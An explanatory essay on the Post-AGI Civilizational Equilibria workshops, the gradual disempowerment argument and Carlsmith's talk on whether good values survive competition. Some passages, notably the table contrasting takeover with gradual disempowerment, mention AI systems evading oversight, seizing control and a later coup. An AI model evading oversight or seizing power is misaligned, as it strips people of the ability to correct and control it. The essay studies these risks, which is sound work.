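# Are There Any Good Post-AGI Equilibria? The Question Behind the Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop

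## The workshop and what its question asks

Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria is a series of workshops on what society might settle into after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can. Researchers from machine learning, economics, political science and other fields have met three times to discuss whether any lasting arrangement would leave humans with real influence over their future. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, organised the first meeting with Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, according to an attendee's account, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025). Earlier that year the four had argued, with others, that people could lose their influence through ordinary competition, without any AI seizing power. They called this gradual disempowerment, and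 the workshop grew out of that argument.

The first workshop took place in Vancouver on 14 July 2025, alongside ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, a recap by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the Toronto research centre that supported the event, lists thirteen talks. The recordings of the two keynotes, by Joe Carlsmith and Richard Ngo, last 29 and 23 minutes, and most of the others last five to eight. The second workshop, titled "Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance", was in San Diego on 3 December 2025, overlapping with NeurIPS, another large conference. The third returned to the original title and was held at the Lighthaven venue in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026.

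In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, recorded a few weeks after the first round, Duvenaud gave its full title as "Post-AGI civilizational equilibria: Are there any good ones?" In their first announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the organisers said they hoped to learn "which positive equilibria are stable, if any". The difficulty in both wordings is finding a future that is both pleasant and durable, though it is easy to imagine futures with either quality alone.

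### Stable is one thing, good is another

An equilibrium is a state of society that its own pressures tend to maintain without constant outside effort. Duvenaud gives clickbait as an example of competition with bad results. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and its creators know what they are making, but any creator who switches to long educational videos loses views.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose two channels compete for views. If both make long videos, each gets 100 views. If one switches to clickbait, it gets 150 and the other falls to 50. If both make clickbait, each gets 90. Clickbait brings in more views whatever the other channel does (150 against 100, or 90 against 50), so both end up making it. This outcome is stable, even though both channels and their viewers would be better off if both made long videos. Long videos are unstable because either channel gains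 by switching to clickbait.

A platform could preserve the better outcome by deducting 60 views from any channel that posts clickbait. A channel that switched to clickbait would then get 90 views instead of 100, so neither channel would want to switch. But the outcome would then depend on whether the platform had its own reasons to keep enforcing the rule. Much of the dispute about life after AGI has a similar structure. It is not hard to describe laws and payments under which people would live well, but it is harder to explain why governments and companies would maintain them once they no longer needed human workers.

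For the workshop's question, a good equilibrium is one in which human interests are respected and humans keep meaningful influence. A well-kept pet has its interests respected but lacks meaningful influence. Some people close to the technology would accept the first without the second. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many people in San Francisco regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo that he didn't prefer this outcome, but that he could see no other option and it was better than everyone dying. In his Vancouver keynote, Ngo also gave up on equality of power. He expected future beings to differ so much in intelligence and strength that we should aim for a healthy unequal relationship, like that between parent and child. When someone in the audience asked how to get the love and care started, Ngo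 acknowledged, among other things, that there was lots of work to do, according to Schaeffer's notes.

Duvenaud is less willing to separate welfare from influence. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *AI:AM #4* (June 2026), a host asked him whether it matters who is in control as long as humans flourish. He answered that most people through most of history could survive bad government because even a conqueror needed them to work and raise children. He thinks starvation becomes a real risk if rulers no longer need people for this.

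Even people who agree that humans should keep their influence want other things too. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, listed what a good outcome would have to avoid all at once: humans losing control early, humans mistreating AIs, present-day values being locked in so firmly that nobody can correct them, and violent conflict. The hardest to avoid on his list was any group continually gaining power and resources faster than everyone else. Even a small difference in growth can cause trouble over long periods. A group that starts with 1% of the world's resources, and whose holdings grow by 1% a year relative to everyone else's, would own half the total after about 460 years.

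### The five questions of the first announcement

The organisers proposed five questions for discussion in Vancouver and called them empirical, although most of them concern a world nobody has observed.

*Could alignment of single AIs to single humans be enough to solve global coordination problems?* AI alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. If giving every person a loyal AI were enough, the AI labs' technical work would also produce a good society, and political scientists would have little left to do. The clickbait example gives some reason for doubt, because giving each channel a loyal AI wouldn't change the channels' incentives. But loyal AIs might help the channels see the trap and agree on a way out. Duvenaud expects both effects and says it is not clear which will dominate.

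*Will agency operate at ever-larger scales, at multiple scales, or in some other way?* Agency here means the capacity to pursue goals, which people have and firms or states may have too. Answering the question would help us identify the players. Duvenaud's version is "what is stable at the top?" In his view, if a single world government is likely to form and last, the urgent task is to steer it or make room in it for pluralism. If large powers always break up, the task is to slow the competition that would otherwise consume any surplus. He thinks history lies between these extremes, as empires grow, become rigid and fall, and he doubts that "equilibrium" is quite the right word for such a cycle.

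*Are there several qualitatively different basins of attraction for future civilisations?* In the study of dynamical systems, a basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system ends up in the same place, just as every marble released inside a bowl rolls to the same bottom. If there is only one basin, choices made today could change how fast civilisation reaches its destination, but not the destination itself. A modest push at the right time could permanently change where civilisation ends up if there are several.

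*Do Malthusian conditions necessarily make it hard to preserve uncompetitive, idiosyncratic values?* Under Malthusian conditions, competitors multiply until resources allow only bare survival, so a group that devotes resources to art, leisure or kindness can be outgrown by a rival that puts them into growth. If the answer is yes, a good equilibrium has to limit competition, because the competitors' good intentions won't be enough. Carlsmith's keynote, "Can goodness compete?", took up this question, as did a later talk by Beren Millidge in San Diego.

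*What evidence could help us tell which trajectory we are on?* An answer would allow people to notice a bad drift while they could still act on it, though it wouldn't show which destinations exist. This is the only one of the five questions that researchers can study with data they already have. Duvenaud told The Cognitive Revolution that his main technical project is now work on this kind of question. He is assembling texts sorted strictly by date, so that researchers can give a model only what people knew in, say, the 1950s and check its forecasts against what happened in the 1960s. If a method passed such tests for many past decades, people would have some reason to trust its forecasts for the next one.

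### How the programme changed

Several speakers in Vancouver treated AI as a problem of institutions. Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute argued that a plan for alignment has to include the institutions that build and deploy AI. The legal scholar Kirthana Singh Khurana argued that corporations, like AI, need steering towards the public good and are a place to try out methods for doing so. Stephen Casper of MIT spoke about very capable open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, proposed the most concrete plan, which was to flood the internet with examples of AIs acting on good values, so that later models trained on that text adopt those values by default. Duvenaud did not think this would fully solve anything, but he liked that it was definite enough to work on. Other talks, on competition between states,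 cultural feedback and economic scenarios, dealt with particular mechanisms.

For the San Diego workshop, Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues (2025) dropped the language of basins and scales. In *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, they divided the subject into the three domains of the new title. On economics, they asked which ways of redistributing economic power would be politically stable; on culture, what happens when AIs develop their own parallel culture; and on governance, how humans can stay involved when machines are more efficient and do better work. Specialists can address these questions more easily than a question about agency in general, and the draft programme included specialists such as the economist Anton Korinek and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

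The same announcement also asked participants to assume that AI will eventually transform society and that people will be able to control or align even its advanced forms. The second assumption rules out the takeover scenario, in which misaligned AI systems seize control from humans. If human influence still declines under these assumptions, the cause must be how people, firms and states use AI that works as intended, and solving alignment would not be enough to prevent the decline.

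This is a sensible way to isolate a problem, but any reassuring answer holds only if alignment succeeds. The second assumption also leaves open whose intentions the AI serves, and an AI that faithfully serves a government may act against that government's citizens. Participants also had different reasons for accepting the assumption. Douglas noticed two camps in San Diego. One thought alignment was easy and wanted to get on with the remaining problems, while the other thought it was hard and hoped that a close look at those problems would persuade people to halt AGI altogether.

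For the Berkeley round, the organisers returned to equilibria and asked "What good stable states might we hope to reach" in the announcement *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026). Political economy replaced much of what had been economics and governance, and included an explicit question about equilibria that preserve non-competitive human values. The larger change was that the organisers now also asked how AIs will think about themselves, what forces will shape their dispositions, and whether there are convergent notions of goodness that would mean something to digital beings. In San Diego, most of the questions had been about what AI would do to human institutions. The announced speakers included Paul Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future" and David Krueger on "The Mechanics of Pausing AGI". Pausing AGI is an odd subject for a workshop about what comes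 after it, but it is relevant for anyone who suspects that there are no good post-AGI equilibria.

### The verdicts so far

After the Vancouver workshop, Duvenaud wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025) that still nobody had proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He did not think doom was obvious, but the best plan he knew of was to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold. He wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. He also worried that the event would give outsiders the impression that experts were calm and had the matter under control.

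He described the result to 80,000 Hours as "no slam dunks" and the beginnings of a field. He was most pleased that one speaker, Liam Patell, had come to rebut another, Morgan MacInnes, on whether competition forces states to neglect their citizens, because it meant someone had finally taken a position clear enough to be wrong. Schaeffer, however, wrote that he could not tell whether MacInnes's talk was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong.

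Douglas was somewhat more hopeful after San Diego. He wrote that nobody had good answers to how the world could be nice for humans after AGI, but that the participants seemed to be converging on useful perspectives and approaches. He also observed that people seemed to grow less gloomy mainly from seeing others work hard on the problem, and gloomier from thinking about it themselves, which is a reason to be careful with such impressions. Another participant replied that there had been fairly little specific, technical discussion of the economics and politics of a post-AGI world, mostly because thinking about these questions is nobody's job and only partly because they are hard. If that is right, the lack of a good answer after two rounds is weak evidence that none exists, because few people have looked for one full-time.

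By June 2026, a month after Berkeley, Duvenaud could describe what some people had sketched when they tried to think through a good outcome. Earth would become a "slow zone". Its rules would limit how many children people have, forbid people to build their own AIs, and forbid AIs to work out how to influence human behaviour. The AIs would hold enormous computing power and wait for humans to decide what they want. The rules would also have to ban research and start-ups from the first day, since any of them could set off a new round of runaway growth. Duvenaud called the trade-off between banned intellectual activity and extra years of roughly present-day life "horrifyingly strong".

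It is doubtful that a slow zone is an equilibrium at all. It looks more like the video platform docking views, because somebody would have to enforce the rules indefinitely against people and machines that would gain by breaking them. Duvenaud preferred closing the few factories that make the most advanced chips, an idea he credited to Krueger. That would ease the pressure toward runaway growth along every route without requiring anyone to police every computer, though he said he was no expert on chip manufacturing. He put his probability of doom at about 80%, "depending on how you define it".

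## The argument behind the question: losing influence without a takeover

The case for doubting that any good equilibrium exists comes from a paper that Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud released in January 2025. Its central idea is that modern societies serve people fairly well because they cannot run without them, and that AI could end this dependence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version for ICML, warn of an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence" over the economy, culture and states. Their argument has six claims:

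1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought instead, people's influence weakens in both respects, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
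4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can make drift in the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough together, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

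The fifth claim matters because the catastrophe in the last claim requires two corrections to fail at about the same time. Voters could use the state to correct the economy if only the economy drifted, and a rich and well-informed public could push back against a state that drifted on its own.

### Influence that nobody exercises on purpose

Societal alignment is the degree to which a system such as an economy or a state produces what humans want. Voting and consumer choice are explicit ways of maintaining it. There is also an implicit way, which is easy to miss because every society so far has had it.

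Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory's waste water makes its workers ill and costs the owner $1.5 million a year in lost output. A filter costs $1 million a year, so the owner installs one out of self-interest, without a law requiring it. Then machines replace four-fifths of the workers. Illness now costs the owner only $300,000 a year, less than the filter. The townspeople can still vote for a law that requires the filter, but the owner now pays most of the town's taxes and can threaten to leave. Their explicit influence as voters has therefore weakened, along with the implicit influence they had because the owner needed healthy workers.

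In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the argument and thinks its authors understate it. He says that existing systems are often terrible at satisfying human preferences and get by because there is so much surplus to waste. He also thinks the paper gives too little weight to physical rebellion. Even dictators have had to keep their people alive and productive and avoid provoking a revolt, and he expects AI to remove those limits too.

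### The economy, culture and the state

By the paper's figures, labour earns about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms therefore have to offer jobs that people will take and goods that people will buy. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would the spending that wages support. Firms would then produce for the remaining buyers, who would be governments, other firms and owners of capital.

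Many economists would object that there is always more work to do, because comparative advantage lets people gain from trading with machines that are better at everything, as long as they specialise in whatever they are least bad at. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but he told 80,000 Hours that hiring people may not be worth the trouble, just as firms wouldn't want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. A slow worker who makes mistakes can have negative value in a process that machines run at their own speed. Employers' goodwill wouldn't protect many jobs either, since a hospital that let a human operate when a machine was safer would look reckless. Once employers think this way, investors also have less reason to pay for universities and training.

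The argument about culture is less familiar, and Duvenaud credits it mainly to Kulveit. On this view, norms and ideas spread by being copied from mind to mind, and may or may not be good for the people who hold them. In the past, a group with sufficiently harmful norms tended to shrink or adopt another group's. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a Christian sect he describes as believing in no violence and no sex. Wealth and a more global culture have already weakened this selection. AI could weaken it further, because machines that write, read and talk to each other can keep an idea in circulation whether or not it is good for any human. People would also take in more of their culture through conversations with machines, so they would have reason to fight over the values that developers write into those machines.

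This is the hardest of the three mechanisms to test. The paper's argument gives a reason harmful ideas might last longer than they used to, but it doesn't establish that AI-made culture must favour people's disempowerment, and people can still turn off a machine or ignore what it writes.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers, officials and workers. Duvenaud thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. A government with automated offices and an automated army would lose that motive and might gain one to restrict people. Duvenaud says democracies can tolerate disruptive protest while most people have jobs, but perhaps not when 30% or 40% of the population has free time and depends on public payments.

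The nearest existing comparison is the rentier state, which lives on income from oil or another resource instead of taxes on its citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison to AI and names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It also says that most people in such states live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi citizens. Saudi Arabia fits the argument better as a country where oil money pays for public jobs and services while citizens don't elect their government. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway provides little evidence about a state that doesn't need its citizens' work or taxes.

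Mowshowitz doubts that taxes are the crucial link. He thinks ordinary people's influence comes mostly from what they could do if the system treated them badly enough, including refusing to work. This version of the argument doesn't assume that governments listen to taxpayers in particular, but it has the same conclusion if AI can do the work.

### Rich and powerless, or simply poor

Relative disempowerment means that humans lose influence compared with AI systems and the institutions that run on them, even if living standards rise. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure what they need. Most people would probably welcome the early stages of relative disempowerment. Duvenaud expects cheaper goods, better services and perhaps a long period in which humans enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them.

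Relative loss can turn into absolute loss when something is scarce. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the human share of income falls from all of it to 5%. People are then five times richer. But if land prices have risen as much as the economy, human income buys only a twentieth as much land as it used to, even though nobody has taken anything from anyone. Duvenaud imagines a later stage when a family's single acre looks "criminally decadent", because the same sunlight and energy could run millions of virtual beings.

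According to Wiblin's summary of their interview, Duvenaud also admitted that he has no conclusive argument for why humans couldn't go on collecting a small rent forever. His evidence is mostly by analogy. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet it largely missed out on the new wealth. This shows that ownership at the start of a transformation doesn't guarantee a share of the gains, but not that owners end up destitute. By Duvenaud's own account, the aristocrats became only a little poorer.

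According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a loss of influence becomes an existential concern when people have permanently lost the means to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. By this standard, a large loss of influence is not by itself a catastrophe. A society could hand over most of its work and still be safe if it could take the work back.

### How a remedy can make things worse

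Taxing AI profits and paying the money to people without wages is the most obvious response to mass automation, and it illustrates how the problems reinforce one another. In an economy with an output of 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to profits, a 40% tax on both raises 40, including 24 from wages. If automation then raises output to 250, with wages of 10 and profits of 240, the same tax raises 100. The state can pay out 50 to replace all the lost wages and keep 50 for itself, compared with 40 before.

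Household incomes have recovered, but citizens now depend on payments from a state that has little need of their work or taxes. Taxes on wages used to supply 60% of the state's revenue and now supply 4%. A strike used to stop production and now hardly slows it. The payments make up half of the state's budget, so cutting them is the largest saving available. The companies that pay nearly all the tax are well placed to ask for favours, and they can spend some of their profits on persuading the public.

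They may also turn on one another. When people create their own wealth, one person's success need not take much from anyone else. Duvenaud compares people who all live on a fixed pot of public money to baby birds cheeping for food, because whatever one gets leaves less for the others. He concedes that this changes if people can persuade the government to enlarge the pot.

Even the first step, raising enough money, is less certain than these round numbers suggest. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models automation in the European Union, where most countries tax capital more lightly than labour. In its main calibration, value added rises by 12%, but pressure on public budgets also increases when spending on services responds to demand. If foreign investors own all the new capital, budgets suffer even without that extra spending. The model holds tax rules fixed, so its results are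 a reason to change the rules and don't show that taxing AI must fail. The position paper on token taxes urges governments to legislate before they lose the incentive to. Acting early would help get the law passed, but it is less clear what would stop a later government from repealing it.

### Why this is a different problem from a takeover

Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists evading oversight and executing long-term plans among the abilities that could lead to AI systems operating outside anyone's control. Gradual disempowerment requires neither ability, since a cheap bookkeeping program can replace a bookkeeper without deceiving anyone.

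| | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually abrupt | Step by step, though possibly within a few years |
| Does an AI seek power? | Yes | It need not; people hand over tasks because AI does them better |
| Is aligning each AI enough? | Largely, if the alignment is reliable | Probably not, because competition between the people and institutions using AI continues |
| Who must act? | Mainly AI developers and their regulators | Also legislatures, firms, voters and cultural institutions, across many countries |
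| Which remedies follow? | Alignment research, tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring and containment | Taxes on AI revenue, human oversight of key decisions, stronger democratic institutions and tracking of human influence |

"Gradual" here means only that there is no single decisive moment, so the loss of influence could still be quick. Mowshowitz mentions an estimate of five to ten years and thinks the point of no return could come sooner. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a gradual loss of influence followed by a coup or some other fast seizure of power, once citizens have lost touch with the state and machines make up much of the army. A takeover also remains a separate worry. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios in November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models.

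Mowshowitz calls preventing takeover and other early disasters "Phase 1". In "Phase 2", AI does what its users intend and is better than humans at nearly everything, and humans somehow have to keep effective control of the future. The remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose are for Phase 2, and he finds them worthwhile but inadequate. A rule that humans must approve important decisions achieves little if they can't follow the reasoning and know they will lose their jobs if they argue. If the law bars AIs from owning property, an AI could pay a human to hold it. Researchers have begun trying to measure human influence, which would reveal a decline but not provide a way to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

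An engineer trying to keep control of an AI can look for a method that makes the system do what people intend. Preserving human influence over society is a problem about equilibria, because a tax, an oversight rule or a social norm has to survive elections, lobbying and competition from countries that don't have it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Gradual disempowerment is the reverse possibility, in which somebody controls every AI system but people still lose the things they care about. Because of this possibility, the San Diego workshop could assume successful alignment and still have a problem to discuss.

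### Would people really let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this picture leaves out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes the risks worse. In a real society, harm can also produce resistance that reduces the harm, as a thermostat turns on the cooling when a room gets too hot.

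Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots against threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier victims of automation. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and a resistance movement of people who have lost out. He does not expect the whole world to follow one path, because Europe, China and the United States have such different institutions.

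People may even react before AGI arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity," in which the expectation of a technological breakthrough causes a social upheaval strong enough to redirect or prevent it. A prediction of disempowerment could then prove false because it frightened people into action.

Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect an AI-equipped security apparatus to contain it. Jedlička finds this treatment too brief, but his own historical examples offer limited reassurance. He acknowledges that the direct effects of the Luddite and Swing revolts were often short-lived. The writers' strike had force because studios needed writers, and such strikes stop working when employers no longer need the strikers. Resistance therefore seems most promising early, while people still have work to withhold and soldiers can still refuse orders. Duvenaud's argument about protest also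 favors early resistance, since late unrest could prompt a government to take away people's freedoms.

Jedlička concedes that suppressed upheavals can strengthen the existing order, that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and that past societies' success in correcting themselves doesn't guarantee the same success against AI that is smarter than people. I take from his criticism that a smooth, uniform decline is unlikely and that the paper should have said more about conflict. But people would still lose influence in a turbulent decline, and none of the mechanisms he describes makes ordinary people likely to win those conflicts.

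### Would an aligned superintelligence solve the rest?

Another objection is that even if human labour becomes worthless, this won't matter very much. If we had superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, and it truly served the people it worked for, it would notice that they were losing influence, explain where this was heading and suggest a way out. Shareholders could ask their AIs whether they were about to lose control of their companies, and politicians could ask the same about their states. Few of them would choose to become powerless after a clear warning. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger see gradual disempowerment as a problem but not an existential threat by itself.

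Duvenaud calls AI advisers of this kind the biggest reason for hope. But he points out that people can foresee a bad outcome and still fail to coordinate to prevent it, as when they see a world war coming or watch companies grow more bureaucratic. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have fully loyal AIs, since such an AI would help to organise an effective protest or even a coup. Officials might keep the loyal versions for themselves and leave everyone else with restricted ones.

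The objection also depends on whom the superintelligence serves. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that a few people controlling aligned AGI would have far more power than any existing technology gives anyone, and that plausibly nobody can be trusted with it. Greenblatt's kind of argument is compatible with this outcome. It gives good reasons to think that *some* humans would keep control, which counts against the claim that humanity as a whole would lose out to its own institutions. It gives much less reason to think that people who aren't shareholders or heads of state would keep any. A single benevolent superintelligence might treat them better, but they would be in the position of the well-kept pet.

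Another possibility is that many people have loyal AIs and compete on roughly equal terms. Much then depends on whether keeping humans in charge causes a one-time loss or a loss every year. For example, two companies might start at equal size, but one hands everything to its AIs while the other gives humans the final say. If human control makes the second company lose 10% of its resources once, and both grow equally fast afterwards, it keeps about 47% of their combined resources indefinitely. If it loses 5% relative to its rival every year, its share falls to about 7% after 50 years.

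Optimists expect a one-off competitive disadvantage, because humans could set the goals and let loyal AIs pursue them as efficiently as any rival would. Pessimists expect the disadvantage to recur, because people would have to check that each new generation of AIs was still loyal, and a competitor could skip the checks. In his Vancouver keynote, Joe Carlsmith raised the same worry more generally, asking whether having good values is a competitive disadvantage.

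## Philosophical and evolutionary arguments: do good values survive competition?

Carlsmith worries that competition rewards power, which is not the same as goodness. If agents can always gain a little power by giving up a little goodness, a long enough competition could leave nothing good. In a longer version of the keynote, given in San Francisco the same month, he compares this to an intense job where people get only as much holiday as keeps them working. Harsher competition might erode leisure, beauty and even consciousness, if unconscious workers did the job for less. He is considering the very long run, and he assumes that a good future requires agents with good values to hold a decent share of power.

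### Human labour can lose while human values compete

Carlsmith doesn't think *humans* can compete. Near the limits of technology, he thinks there will be almost no jobs that biological humans do most efficiently, and he is unconvinced by the hope that everyone will still want human priests and poets. Keeping human labour important would require massive limits on competition, and he doubts this is the right path in the long term.

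But people can direct others' work according to their own values. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values that guide it, and the children are what the parents value. Most workers today supply both the labour and the values, and work largely for their own benefit, so these three roles are easy to conflate. After AGI, AIs could do the earning and fighting and give the proceeds to humans, who would spend them on whatever they care about. Carlsmith finds this picture alien and questionable in many ways, but uses it to isolate the question of whether good values would still lose if AIs worked as well for good people as for anyone else.

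Good values might not survive competition, because they can carry two separate disadvantages. The first is that it may be hard to make an AI pursue goodness. Goodness is harder to measure than clicks, so a company that wants only clicks may get a capable AI sooner. Better alignment research can reduce this disadvantage, but not the second, which comes from the content of the values. An AI that perfectly serves someone who refuses to lie will lose contests that can only be won by lying. Carlsmith thinks this second disadvantage is the cleanest way to state what people still find frightening about gradual disempowerment once they assume that alignment is solved.

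### Races that everyone would rather stop

A negative-sum dynamic is competition that leaves every participant worse off than an available alternative would. Carlsmith's examples are an arms race and a race to colonise the universe in which everyone wastes resources to go faster. Like the two channels that end up making clickbait, the competitors would all gain from an agreement to stop, so the problem is making that agreement credible. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this, since nobody wants the waste and better technology may make commitments easier to keep.

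Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and was on the programme in Berkeley, has described how AI could help. His essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, written in a personal capacity, starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap. In one of his examples, the driver of a diesel truck wants to use a residential street. Say 60 households would each accept 10 cents to put up with the fumes, $6 in all, and a detour would cost the driver $4. Today nobody would negotiate 60 contracts over $6. If every household had an AI agent that could bargain for almost nothing, the truck's agent would be quoted $6 and choose the detour.

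The truck would also go round if the driver had a right to use the street, because the residents could pay, say, $5 to keep it away. But then the residents would be poorer instead of the driver, and they might not have the money. Krier accepts that bargaining can't settle who starts with which rights, and leaves that to law and democratic politics. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute site, which published the essay, adds that the rich would have better agents and could use them to cheat everyone else.

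Krier also concedes that rulers can't credibly promise not to abuse their power later, because nobody above them can enforce the promise. Automated audits and public records would make abuse harder, but a state that no longer needs its citizens might switch these safeguards off. Finally, he says that stopping someone who intends to release a pathogen is the state's job, not a matter for bargaining. His proposal therefore helps with conflicts in which every side would prefer a deal.

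### Rivals who want the race

Some rivals wouldn't prefer one. Carlsmith approaches them through the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage because they can copy whatever their rivals do. Paul Christiano brought the term into discussions of AI with *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). For example, a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might compete with an AI that wants only paperclips. Both need energy, factories and defences, and can get them in the same ways. They differ only in what they finally make, so neither has an edge.

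Carlsmith's counterexample is a rival with locust-like values, which cares only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. On reaching a galaxy, a locust might burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next one. Even the paperclip maker wouldn't do that, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips. It would gladly sign a treaty against burning galaxies, but a locust would gain nothing from one. A locust might accept a border if war would slow it down, but it would keep burning everything on its own side.

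How much a 1% speed advantage matters depends on whether the fleets are heading for the same places. If two fleets set out for the same galaxy a million light years away, one at 90% of the speed of light and the other 1% faster, the faster fleet arrives about 11,000 years earlier and would also be first at every later stop. If the fleets spread out in different directions, the faster one reaches only about 3% more space in the same time. Carlsmith says he is not an expert on the physics, and some people he knows think everyone will travel at the same maximum speed.

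He lists several other ways the assumption could fail:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal.
- The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny.
- Good agents may have to protect frail biological humans, whom an enemy can threaten.
- A rival that doesn't care what its successors value saves the expense of keeping them loyal.
- Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others.
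- Less reflective or cautious agents may move faster, even if they make mistakes by their own standards.

The success of liberal societies is some evidence that decent arrangements can compete. Carlsmith thinks it is weak evidence, because only a few of the possible political strategies have been tested in about 100 years of history.

### Limiting competition, and its dangers

If a rival wants the bad outcome, the remaining option is to stop it from arising or from growing strong enough to matter. That could mean banning the creation of agents with locust-like values, or limiting space colonisation, reproduction, technology and weapons. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require much of this, and he finds it frightening. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

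Controlling competition may not be possible. The enforcers would have to foresee outside threats, prevent conflict among themselves and keep their own values from drifting without freezing all growth and learning. It may not be desirable either, because people who call for more control imagine their favourite version and may get a different one. Carlsmith mentions totalitarian rule, stagnation, and guilds and monopolies that keep newcomers out. A listener added that a civilisation that had restrained itself might later meet aliens that hadn't. Carlsmith agreed that it would then lose or get caught in an arms race, though he guesses that there are no aliens within reach.

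Whether these dangers are worth accepting depends partly on how much locusts could take. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of Carlsmith's talk thinks it about 80% likely that conflict in space favours defenders, because distances are so great that whoever reached resources first could protect them with a small fraction of those resources, unless an attacker spent far more. On this view, leaving locusts completely alone would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The estimate roughly assumes that locusts would ruin nearly everything if attackers have the advantage, and very little otherwise.

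But an advantage for defenders also makes it more valuable to arrive first, and locusts burn galaxies to travel faster. Defence would protect what good agents already held, but it wouldn't help them reach the rest first. Commenters raise this race as a separate danger, because people who want to reflect before launching probes would fall behind. The commenter who gave the 80% figure also agrees that the world would need serious safeguards until people knew which side had the advantage.

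How bad a world of locusts would be depends largely on how closely the things people value are tied to the traits that win. Locusts would have to be extremely intelligent to build spaceships and defeat rivals, and Carlsmith thinks it an open question whether all minds that can reflect on themselves are conscious. He is less hopeful that locusts would feel pleasure or be kind to the weak. He concludes that unlimited competition could plausibly be very bad, and that this is reason enough not to try it.

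### Competition as the source of kindness

In San Diego, Millidge argued that they are tied quite closely. He was answering Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch", which describes how competition can destroy everything that doesn't help competitors win. AIs can copy themselves quickly, so a world with trillions of them could soon reach Malthusian conditions, with barely enough resources for each. The fear is that every AI would then become the same ruthless maximiser of power and reproduction, whatever values its makers had given it.

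Millidge pointed out that plankton already live under such conditions, and one super-plankton has not replaced all the others. One reason is that an organism has limited energy and can't be best at everything. Another is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. Suppose one strain grows so well that it makes up 90% of the plankton in a bay. A parasite that attacks only this strain finds a host almost everywhere, while a parasite of a strain with a 1% share rarely finds one. Parasites of the common strain therefore multiply, its lead shrinks, and rarer strains recover. Millidge compared this to weaker countries banding together against one that is taking over. Carlsmith similarly told a listener that competitiveness has no single ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land.

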